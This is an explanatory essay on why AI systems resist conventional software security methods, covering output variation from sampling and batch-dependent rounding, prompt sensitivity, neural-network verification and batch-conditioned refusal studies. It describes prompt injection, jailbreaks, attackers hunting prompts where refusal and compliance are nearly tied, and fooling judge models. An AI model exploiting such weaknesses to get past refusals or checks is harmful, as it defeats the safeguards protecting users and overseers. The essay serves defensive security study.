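# Non-determinism, human language and multimodal inputs as sources of difficulty in securing AI systems

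## What software security assumes, and what changes with AI models

Software security means keeping a program to its intended behaviour when someone is trying to make it do something else. Engineers developed its methods over several decades for programs that people write line by line. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, is also software, but its developers trained it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the output came close enough to what they wanted. Nobody wrote down the rules it uses to turn a question into an answer. Such a model can answer the same request in different ways, takes instructions in ordinary human language, and often accepts pictures and sound as well as text. Each of these properties causes problems for the older methods.

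### A login form

The specification for a bank's login page, for example, requires the page to admit a person whose name and password match a record, turn everyone else away, and lock the account after five failures. It also defines what counts as a valid username, say 3 to 30 characters, all letters or digits. That rule is a small formal grammar. A one-line check can decide whether any string fits the rule and reject those that don't before other code processes them. The check also gives the same result every time it is run on the same string.

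Suppose a tester finds that a name of 31 characters crashes the page. A programmer traces the crash to a line that compares the name's length with the wrong number, corrects the line and ships a patch. She also writes a regression test, which submits a 31-character name whenever anyone changes the program and fails if the crash comes back. Every overlong name goes through the same comparison, so a result for 31 characters is good evidence about 32 or 300.

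Security depends on the grammar of valid inputs more than it seems to. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (December 2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues proposed treating the inputs a program accepts as a language in the mathematical sense, and its input-handling code as a machine that recognises that language. For the simplest languages, such as the user-name rule, a machine with a fixed number of states is enough. Languages with nested structure need a machine with more memory. For the most expressive languages, no general procedure can decide whether an input is valid. They concluded that nobody can in practice secure a system whose valid inputs cannot be parsed simply.

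Software security also assumes that a vulnerability can be patched, which *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) describes as correcting a programming mistake with a simple, localized change. Lohn and Hoffman thought this would rarely be possible in machine learning, because data shape a model more than a programmer's code does and there is seldom a faulty line to find. One of their examples is the winning entry in a competition to harden an image classifier. Its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent and it needed additional training on over a billion images, yet the alterations it was meant to resist still worked more than half the time. Those figures are old and are weak evidence about current image models, but the lack of a faulty line to correct is a more lasting problem.

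### How a language model produces text

Software first splits the text into tokens, each often a word or part of one, and exchanges every token for a vector, a long list of numbers. The whole sequence is the model's context. The network combines the vectors layer by layer and ends with a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

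*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. With three candidate tokens scoring 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At 0.5 the leader's share rises to 87 percent, and at 2 it drops to 51. The formula has no value at zero, so by convention a temperature of zero means that the software always takes the most probable token. Whichever token comes out goes onto the end of the context, and the calculation starts again for the next one. One different token early in an answer is therefore part of the input for everything after it.

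The context usually mixes text from several parties. An email assistant might receive the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a message from a stranger, one after the other. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the developer's part more weight. But the markers are also tokens, and no code enforces that priority. Writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there is no data or instruction inside the model, only a next token to predict. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), likewise attributes many vulnerabilities of language-model applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel.

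Vision-language models are language models that also take images. In a typical one, an encoder cuts the picture into small squares and turns them into vectors of the same kind as those for text, which enter the same sequence. Models that take sound directly do something similar with short slices of a recording. The same layers then process everything, so a photograph of a written sentence can influence the output much as the typed sentence would, but a filter that searches typed text for that sentence won't find it.

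An agent is a model that can act through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Ordinary code around the model picks tool requests out of its output, carries them out and adds the results to the context. Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody supplies text or other content as data and the model follows it as an instruction. It is indirect when the content comes from a third party, as with the stranger's email. A jailbreak is an attack in which the user gets the model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. NIST distinguishes the two in roughly the same way, but it also recognises "direct" prompt injection by the user, so the terms overlap.

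Attack success rate has no entry in NIST's glossary and needs more care than the other terms, because it can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If a test runs 100 scenarios with ten attempts each, and 50 attempts succeed across 40 of the scenarios, the rate is 5 percent by attempt or 40 percent by scenario.

### Three properties that share a name

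Non-determinism means that the same request to the same model can produce different outputs. People use the word for two mechanisms, and often misapply it to a third property.

At any temperature above zero, the software deliberately picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Suppose a model given a forbidden request assigns 98 percent probability to a token that begins a refusal and 2 percent to one that begins an answer. At temperature 1, about one in fifty responses to that request will begin with the answer token, although neither the request nor the model has changed.

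The way a model is served can make its output vary even when sampling is off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that an open model, Qwen3-235B, produced 80 different texts when given the same short prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. A server groups requests into batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and batch size affects how rounding errors accumulate, so the same prompt can produce different text. Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model down.

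Even a perfectly repeatable model can be sensitive to wording. It can give the same answer to one prompt every time, and a quite different but equally stable answer to a prompt that a person would read as nearly the same. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) measured repeatability and sensitivity separately. Three commercial models were given a fixed table of gene measurements and asked for a ranked list of twenty genes, ten times with each of two wordings. Repeated runs of one wording agreed almost perfectly. Agreement between the two wordings was measured with the Jaccard index, the number of genes that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. It was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini 3 and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. For two full lists of twenty, 0.74 corresponds to 17 genes in common and 0.08 to 3.

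I would not rely heavily on the 0.08. Riasat points out that one wording stressed statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, so a careful human analyst might also have changed the list. The figure also comes from a single dataset. The perfect 1.00 does not mean that the model was right, either. In another task on the same table, Claude Opus 4.5 consistently returned twenty gene names per run that were not in the table.

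In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models exam questions preceded by a few worked examples, and varied only the character separating the examples, which carries no meaning. They tried 30 characters. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 to 29.4 percentage points for three small open models. A Llama model almost nine times the size of the small Llama model was no less sensitive to the choice. GPT-4o scored 78.6 percent with "@" as the separator and 33.0 percent with "?". Its average over all the separators was 69.3 percent, which suggests that most did little harm and a few did a great deal. A good average offers little security, because attackers look for the bad cases.

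These are all older models, and newer ones may well be more consistent. Still, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (October 2026) calls prompt sensitivity well documented, and *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (April 2026) describes its mechanism as poorly understood.

Sensitivity to small changes in input also makes regression tests less informative, even when a model is perfectly repeatable. The test for the 31-character name was useful because the code checked all overlong names with the same comparison. A model has no such visible comparison. A perfectly repeatable model that refuses one wording of a forbidden request today will refuse that wording tomorrow, but the tester learns much less about whether it will refuse a different wording.

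### The claim, and how far ordinary software already breaks the rules

*Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, published in March 2026 by the security consultancy NVISO, lists four assumptions behind traditional testing: a tester can define the right output for a given input, behaviour is deterministic, the logic is mainly in source code, and security boundaries are explicit. NVISO argues that AI systems break most of these assumptions.

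The claim is sharper, and can be tested against cases, if each source of difficulty is tied to a particular loss. Non-determinism removes repeatable behaviour, so a single passed test proves little. Human language removes the input grammar, and with it the means of telling instructions from data. Images and sound remove the assumption that every input has first passed a check able to read it. Patching does not fit this scheme very well. On Lohn and Hoffman's account, a patch fails because training produced the behaviour, which would also be true of a deterministic model that read only numbers.

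An obvious objection is that conventional software was never as predictable as the login form. Two withdrawal requests can reach a bank's server at the same instant, both read the old balance before either updates it, and both go through. Programmers call this a race condition, and it may show up once in a million runs. They also encounter flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others even though the code hasn't changed.

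Conventional programs have also often failed to enforce the grammar their inputs should follow. Sassaman and colleagues describe a web certificate, the file a site uses to prove its identity, with several names packed into one field. One widely used library read only the first name, Internet Explorer accepted two banks' names from the list, and Firefox accepted every possible name. An abstract from the 2021 LangSec Workshop cites an estimate by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that 80 percent of the entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities involve input validation failures. Patching has had problems too. Lohn and Hoffman themselves give the example of Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws whose fixes came slowly and made computers slower.

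Some official guidance suggests that securing AI differs from securing other software in degree rather than in kind. In its September 2025 slides, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, NIST expects the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for any software. At a workshop, NIST computer scientist Victoria Pillitteri summed up the long-standing view of AI as "fancy software with a little bit extra", according to OODA Loop's *NIST’s AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries*.

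The best reply is that ordinary software bugs can be fixed more completely than weaknesses in AI models. A programmer who understands a race condition can remove it by putting a lock around the balance. David C draws the same contrast with the "confused deputy", a privileged program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can fix the classical kind, but he argues that language models are inherently confusable, so their owners can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. NIST adds that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptography often relies on, and that many defences are adopted because they appear to work. NIST's point seems to me a weaker contrast, since very little ordinary software has such proofs either.

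The closest precedent for a language model may be the human operator. A bank clerk also takes instructions in ordinary language, with no fixed input grammar, and may respond differently to the same request on different days, so a caller may be able to talk the clerk into resetting somebody else's password. Banks can't patch this weakness, so they train clerks and limit what any one of them can do without a second signature. *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, an NCSC post by Martin R from August 2023, suggests a similar limit for machine learning, which is to put a rules-based system on top of the model to prevent it from taking damaging actions even when prompted to. Such a rule is a deterministic safeguard, meaning a check in ordinary code outside the model that gives the same result for the same input, like the one-line check on the user name.

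## Proving a neural network safe: from aircraft collision avoidance to language models

Testing can cover only some of the inputs a program might receive, but formal verification aims to cover all of them. Someone states the desired behaviour mathematically, and a program called a verifier either proves that no input violates it or finds one that does. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to a family of small neural networks that advise drones on avoiding other aircraft. Those networks are deterministic and read only numbers, so they show how hard a proof is even without non-determinism, human language or images.

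### What a property looked like

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern because certified aircraft hardware has little memory. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

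Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Any number of simulations leaves gaps when the inputs vary continuously, so Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and tried to prove them. One requires the network to advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Written out in full, it covers every input in which

- the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, 0.2 to 0.4 radians to the left,
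- its heading is within 0.005 radians of directly opposite,
- the drone flies at 100 to 400 feet per second and the intruder at 0 to 400.

For all of those inputs, the score for "strong right" must be the lowest of the five. The property consists entirely of inequalities between numbers. The verifier searches for a violation, meaning an input in the region for which another score is at least as low. If it can show that none exists, the property holds.

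### Two cases for every unit

Each hidden unit in these networks is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes a weighted sum *x* of the values before it and outputs max(0, *x*). When *x* is positive, the unit is active and outputs *x*; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Each case is linear on its own. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, handles thousands of linear conditions well, but it cannot represent the bend at zero where the two cases meet.

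A toy network in the paper has one input *x* and two units, max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), whose sum is the output. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when *x* lies between −1 and 1. Each unit can be active or inactive, which gives four cases. If only the first unit is active, the output is *x*, which is at most 1. If only the second is active, the output is −*x*, which is also at most 1. If both are active or both are inactive, *x* must be 0, and so is the output. The property therefore holds in every case.

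A third unit could double the four cases to eight, and *n* units can produce up to 2ⁿ. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number.

Reluplex avoids most of these cases. It lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistency during the search, and splits a unit into its two cases only after five repairs. It also keeps tightening the range of values each unit can take. If a unit's input can't fall below zero anywhere in the region, Reluplex rules out the inactive case without a split. Katz and colleagues often found that they needed to split only about 10 percent of the units.

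They also proved that no such trick can be relied on in general, at least on the usual assumption in computer science that P and NP differ. Deciding whether some input gives a ReLU network a specified kind of output is NP-complete. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a classic hard problem: given a list of clauses, each of the form "A or B or C", can some choice of true and false satisfy them all? If true is 1 and false is 0, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

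*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃))

This gives 1 if at least one of the three conditions is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up the results for *n* clauses, and the verifier must determine whether the total can reach *n*. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out quick proofs for particular networks. It still matters for security because, although anyone can check a claimed violation by running the network once on the input said to cause it, nobody knows an equally short check that works for every claim that no violation exists.

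### Run times, and two informative failures

The run times varied widely, even among networks of identical size.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
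| Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

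The violation in the last row was a real fault. For one input, the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. The 35 violations in the second row arose because the formula was wrong, not the networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The researchers reported that this was acceptable.

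Reluplex's proofs could still be wrong, because it uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated rounding error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct verdict.

### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare their verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, where each verifier receives a network, a property and a time limit. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

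The ACAS Xu problems are now routine. In 2026 three verifiers solved all 186 of them, proving 139 properties and finding 47 violations, under a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The leading verifiers run on graphics processors and use bound propagation, which means calculating, layer by layer, a range that must contain every value the network could produce. When the range is too wide to settle the question, they divide the problem into smaller pieces. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

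That is a high share, but the networks are mostly small and the properties narrow. One image-recognition benchmark includes two transformers, the design behind current language models, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training). The benchmark's designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify, and the two label only about 60 percent of their test pictures correctly. The largest network in the competition, VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems involve changes to the input image that range from a single pixel to a slight change in every pixel.

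A network's parameter count only partly determines how hard it is to verify. One benchmark includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five varying inputs, and the two best verifiers solved 20 of its 21 problems. Six much more ordinary image classifiers were harder to verify, even though their developers had trained them to make their resistance to small changes provable. With 1,000 seconds per problem, the verifier α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, and on 14 percent of those for one of the six classifiers. That kind of training also lowers accuracy. At the stricter of two settings on a standard set of small pictures, one classifier labelled 57 percent correctly, and for 35 percent the label was both correct and provably stable.

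Verifiers also contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers built it in two months, mostly with the language model Claude Opus 4.8. Rounding is another problem. The organisers check each claimed violation by running the network on one fixed version of the software, but Ladner and colleagues concede that verdicts very close to a boundary may still depend on numerical details. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic therefore applies to a slightly different network from the one that runs on a server, where rounding also varies with batch size.

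The attention layers in transformers, which determine how much each token affects the others, pose a further mathematical problem. They use the same exponential formula that turns scores into probabilities, and they multiply computed values by one another. These operations are curved, so no finite set of linear cases reproduces them exactly. Verifiers have to enclose the curves between simpler bounds, and if the bounds are too loose, the proof fails even when the property is true. Work on tighter methods includes *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026).

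### Why language models are harder: size and specification

Qwen3-235B, the open model in the Thinking Machines test, has 235 billion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as VGGNet-16 and three million times as many as the larger of the competition's two small transformers. The model runs once for every token, so a proof about a whole answer has to cover hundreds of linked calculations. With sampling switched on, the proof usually can't show that the model will never produce a given output, only that the probability is below some limit.

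*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for proving limits of that kind. It describes existing estimates of rare behaviour in language models as empirical, with no guarantee of accuracy. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead uses formal language theory to work out what a given architecture can and cannot compute. Such results could rule out some behaviours for a whole class of models, but they would not by themselves show that a particular trained model keeps a secret.

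Network size may be the easier obstacle to overcome. Problems that took Reluplex hours or days now take under two minutes, and hardware and algorithms will presumably keep improving. But a faster verifier would still need a property to verify, and nobody has defined one for most of what people want from a language model.

The instruction "do not leak confidential information" is harder to formalize than the "strong right" property. A formal version would have to define the inputs it covers, perhaps all conversations with someone not entitled to the information, and every output that counts as a leak. A leak might be a paraphrase, a translation, a hint spread over several answers, or a plain "yes" to a well-chosen question. Whether a sentence reveals anything can depend on what the reader already knows. With a photograph or a recording as input, the formula would have to describe all of this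 in terms of pixels or sound samples.

Engineers can replace the requirement with one that is easier to state formally, such as "the output never contains this account number in digits", but a model could satisfy it while spelling the number out in words. They could instead have a second model judge whether an answer leaks information, but the proof would then depend on the judge's accuracy, and attackers can also try to fool the judge. Rules about actions, such as which addresses an email may go to, are much easier to write, but they restrict the system around the model, so a proof that they hold doesn't cover the text the model produces.

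In safeNLP, a VNN-COMP benchmark, researchers tried to turn the meaning of sentences into numbers for tasks such as detecting whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. They generated variants of each sentence with the same meaning by changing characters, words or the whole phrasing. A language model converted the variants into points in a 30-dimensional space, and the researchers drew the smallest box containing those points. The verifier then had to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

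This is a proper mathematical property, and it is useful if the variants are well chosen. But a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and many points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also covers only the small classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model's conversion of sentences into points.

Specification is a problem in aviation as well as in language. The 35 acceptable violations show that aviation researchers can write down the wrong property. The ten properties together also don't guarantee that the drone will not collide, and Katz and colleagues left the proof that following the advice avoids collisions to future work. However, they could inspect a violation, agree that it was harmless and correct one inequality, whereas "confidential" has no agreed formula to correct.

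### Using randomness to obtain a guarantee

Researchers can partly avoid the specification problem for image classifiers. They cannot define "cat" in pixels, so they take a picture already labelled as a cat and require the classifier to give the same label to every picture within a certain distance of it. This requirement rules out adversarial examples within that distance, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make the model misclassify them.

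Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved such a property without examining the inside of the network. They build a "smoothed" classifier from any existing one. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of the picture, runs the original classifier on each and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve, and sigma (*σ*) sets its strength.

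Suppose the most common label has probability *p*A among the noisy copies and the runner-up has probability *p*B. The smoothed classifier's answer then cannot change for any alteration smaller than

*R* = (*σ*/2) (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the values below it. For *p*A = 0.9 that point is 1.28, and for *p*B = 0.1 it is −1.28. With *σ* = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

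The reason is geometrical. The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and the classifier labels 90 percent of them correctly. An attacker who alters the picture shifts the whole cloud. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the shift separates the correctly labelled 90 percent from the rest. For this cloud, that boundary lies 0.64 from the centre. Any shorter shift leaves the centre on the correct side, so more than half of the cloud still gets the right label. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone cannot justify a larger radius.

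The theorem holds for any original classifier, even a random one. Non-determinism therefore need not prevent a proof if the randomness has a known distribution and the guarantee concerns the most common answer. In practice nobody can calculate the two probabilities exactly, so the method estimates them from samples. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user can make as low as desired by running the network more times.

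Smoothing was the first method with a guarantee shown to work on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The best classifier gave a provably stable correct label for 49 percent of the pictures at a radius of 0.5, but the figure fell to 12 percent at a radius of 3. These 2019 results show that the method scales, but not how well it performs today.

The distance in the theorem is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with black as 0 and white as 1. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a radius of 0.64 allows a change of about 163 levels in one value, or about 5 levels in each of a thousand values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Brightening all of them by 5 levels would be hard for a person to notice, but the distance from the original would be 7.6, almost twelve times the certified radius.

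A change inside the radius can also alter an image's meaning. On a greyscale scan of an invoice, darkening ten pixels by 50 levels can add a faint decimal point. This moves the image by only 0.62, which is inside the radius, but it may change the amount due by a factor of a hundred. A system that reads invoices should change its answer here, so a guarantee that it won't would guarantee the wrong behaviour.

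Distance is also a poor guide to meaning in text. Replacing one letter can turn "now" into "not" or produce a harmless typing error.

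## One prompt sent a thousand times: why identical requests get different answers

In an experiment published in September 2025, Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. Even at temperature zero, the model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

Each answer ran to 1,000 tokens. The first 102 were the same every time, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, and few readers would notice the difference. Those 8 answers can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split many times later on.

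Cohen and colleagues could base a guarantee on randomness because they chose the noise and knew its distribution. The variation in the Feynman answers is unplanned, and a user can't know its distribution because it depends on what other people are asking the server at the same moment.

### From a rounding error to a different sentence

The variation between answers to identical requests starts with rounding, not with the hardware's parallelism, which engineers often blame. A graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of calculations at once, and adding up their results in whatever order they arrive could change the total from run to run. But a language model's pass from input to scores usually contains no step that depends on which calculation finishes first. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical to the last bit every time.

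A computer keeps only a fixed number of significant digits for each number. Imagine one that keeps three digits and rounds to the nearest value. It can hold 1230 and 23.4 exactly, but it rounds their sum, 1253.4, to 1250. Now suppose it has to add 1230, 23.4 and 23.4.

- From left to right, 1230 + 23.4 gives 1253.4, which rounds to 1250. Adding 23.4 gives 1273.4, which rounds to 1270.
- With the small numbers first, 23.4 + 23.4 gives 46.8. Adding 1230 gives 1276.8, which rounds to 1280.

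The computer followed its rules both times but got two different totals. Real hardware keeps more digits, so the discrepancies are much smaller, but a large model performs billions of additions for every token. In another demonstration, Thinking Machines took eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero, summed them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

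The number of requests in a batch can change the order of addition. When a GPU has plenty of requests to process, each of its many cores can compute a whole sum from beginning to end. With only a few requests, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each long sum across several cores and adds the partial results afterwards. This groups the same numbers differently, as in the example with 1230.

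Batch size depends on how busy the server is. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same answers, so in that sense it is deterministic. But each user sees only their own request and can't control the rest of the traffic, which can change the answer even though no other customers' text leaks into it. Servers that use CPUs instead of GPUs have the same problem.

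Most of these tiny differences have no visible effect. At temperature zero, the output changes only if a difference reverses the order of the two leading tokens, which requires them to be almost tied. The formula that turns scores into probabilities also shows where probabilities are most sensitive. If a token has probability *p* at temperature 1 and its score rises by a small amount *δ*, its probability rises by about

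*p*(1 − *p*) × *δ*

For *p* = 0.5 the increase is 0.25*δ*. For *p* = 0.99 it is about 0.01*δ*, or 25 times smaller.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the variation directly. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on NVIDIA and Huawei chips, placed exam questions in batches of 2 to 16, and recorded how much each question's token probabilities moved when the other questions in its batch changed. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 moved much less, as the formula predicts. The formula fits less well between 0.1 and 0.9, where it predicts almost three times as much movement at 0.5 as at 0.1, but the measured variation was roughly constant.

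The variation was also similar in all four models. Fu and colleagues infer that a model's text will vary less if its probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1, and if its answers are short, because short answers have fewer places to diverge. They also expect a noticeable effect above temperature zero, because the software then draws tokens from probabilities that have shifted.

Because every token feeds into the ones after it, a discrepancy far too small to matter in itself can lead to a different paragraph.

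### What identical answers cost

The remedy is batch invariance, which means keeping the order of addition for each request the same however many others the server is handling. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines used a single procedure for every batch size, which was about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Attention was harder because its sums grow with the length of the text, and the software often has to split them. The engineers fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number. A sum over 1,000 items always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas the usual method might split it into four pieces of 250 one time and a different number the next. With these changes, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

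To measure how much determinism slows a model down, the engineers had a smaller Qwen model write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on a single GPU. This took 26 seconds with the default settings of vLLM, a widely used open program for serving models. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with better attention code took 42, about 60 percent longer than the default. Thinking Machines attributed much of the remaining slowdown to code that nobody had yet optimized, so the gap measured in 2025 could shrink.

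An extra 16 seconds is trivial in a security test, but when jobs take 60 percent longer, a company that serves millions of requests needs correspondingly more hardware to handle the same traffic. The company could test in the deterministic mode and run its product in the fast one, but then the tests would use slightly different arithmetic from the product.

### Do refusals change with the batch?

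Security testers need to know whether the mechanism that made some answers mention Queens can also turn a refusal into compliance. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combined four studies of this question, all at temperature zero.

The first used three small open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and sent them the same prompts in batches of 1 to 32. Some prompts tested safety with harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and questions that probe for social bias. Others tested capability, meaning knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. The capability prompts served as a control, because if batching only disturbed the text at random, safety and capability results should change equally often. Software labelled every response, and Kadadekar counted the labels that changed between batch conditions. Safety labels changed in 0.51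 percent of cases and capability labels in 0.14 percent.

Much of the apparent evidence that batching affects safety in particular came from scoring errors. A reviewer read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. In the other 46, the scoring software had made a mistake, such as treating a reworded refusal as something else. Kadadekar put the corrected rate at about 0.16 percent, or roughly one case in 600.

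The second study covered 15 models and 127,224 records. Between 0 and 2.39 percent of safety labels changed, depending on the model, and across all the models safety labels changed about as often as capability labels. More answers became refusals (159) than refusals became answers (81), whereas an audit of the changed cases in the first study had found more shifts towards unsafe behaviour (26) than towards safe behaviour (18). The type of safety training a model had received showed no detectable connection with how often its safety labels changed. That rate correlated strongly (0.91) with how often the model's text changed at all between batch conditions. Testers could therefore screen for fragile models by comparing texts, before anyone judges whether an answer is harmful.

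The 2.39 percent comes from automatic scoring without a manual check like the one in the first study. If scoring errors accounted for the same proportion of changes as in that study, the figure would fall to about 0.6 percent.

The third study tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch. On a public service, an attacker could deliberately send requests at the same time as a victim, so a strong effect would be worrying. Kadadekar found no overall effect over 14,250 records, but the study could only have detected an effect of at least 4.7 percentage points, and it confirmed in only 22 percent of cases that the requests had shared a batch. Of the 31 changes with a clear direction, 28 were towards unsafe behaviour, but 31 cases are too few to base a defence on.

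The last study tested the cause. Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which a label had appeared to change, using one type of GPU, first with standard vLLM and then with its batch-invariant setting on. Under the standard setting, 22 labels changed, all on safety prompts. Under the batch-invariant setting, no labels or text changed. The order of arithmetic was responsible, at least in these cases. Because the 55 cases were hand-picked, the result can't be used to estimate how often a typical prompt is affected.

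All of this evidence comes from one author's work with small models, and the correction to 0.16 percent depends on a single reviewer. Kadadekar makes no claim about very large models, servers that spread one model over many GPUs, or temperatures above zero.

If the corrected rate is about right, the effect on an overall score is negligible, at one or two changed verdicts in a test of 1,000 prompts. If 10 percent of the attacks in such a test succeed, the margin of error from using only 1,000 prompts is about 2 percentage points either way, more than ten times as large. Sampling randomness also has a bigger effect in many cases. In the earlier example, the model had a 98 percent chance of refusing, so it failed to refuse once in every fifty attempts on average.

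When refusal and compliance are almost tied for a single prompt, the model may refuse it on a lightly loaded test server and comply on a busy one. Attackers look for such prompts. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the batch setting and software that the product will use, which seems sensible and takes little extra work.

### The choice of engine

An inference engine, such as vLLM, is a program that loads and runs a trained model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) identified 200 of these engines and compared five popular ones and a reference library. The researchers ran five open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks at temperature zero, repeating each test twelve times with the same GPU and prompts.

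They also processed one request at a time, which removes the effect of batch size. Under those conditions, an engine's score on a set of school maths problems barely changed between runs, as expected if server load causes the variation. But scores still differed between engines. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 78.5 percent of the problems on the reference library and 61.9 percent on Ollama, a gap of 16.6 percentage points. The two gave different answers to more than 360 of the 1,319 questions. This was by far the worst case. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best and worst engines were 0.09 points apart on the same problems.

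Pape and colleagues traced much of the 16.6-point gap to two of Ollama's default settings; rounding had little to do with it. Ollama put an extra token at the start of the prompt, and removing it raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.4 points. To prevent repetition, Ollama also lowered the probability of tokens that had already appeared in the text. But a maths solution has to repeat numbers and symbols, and turning this penalty off raised the model's score by 11.7 points.

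Most of this gap isn't, strictly speaking, non-determinism, because Ollama produced the lower score as reliably as the reference library produced the higher one. But a company that tests a model on one engine and releases it on another has tested a different system from the one it releases, and inspecting the model's files would not show the difference.

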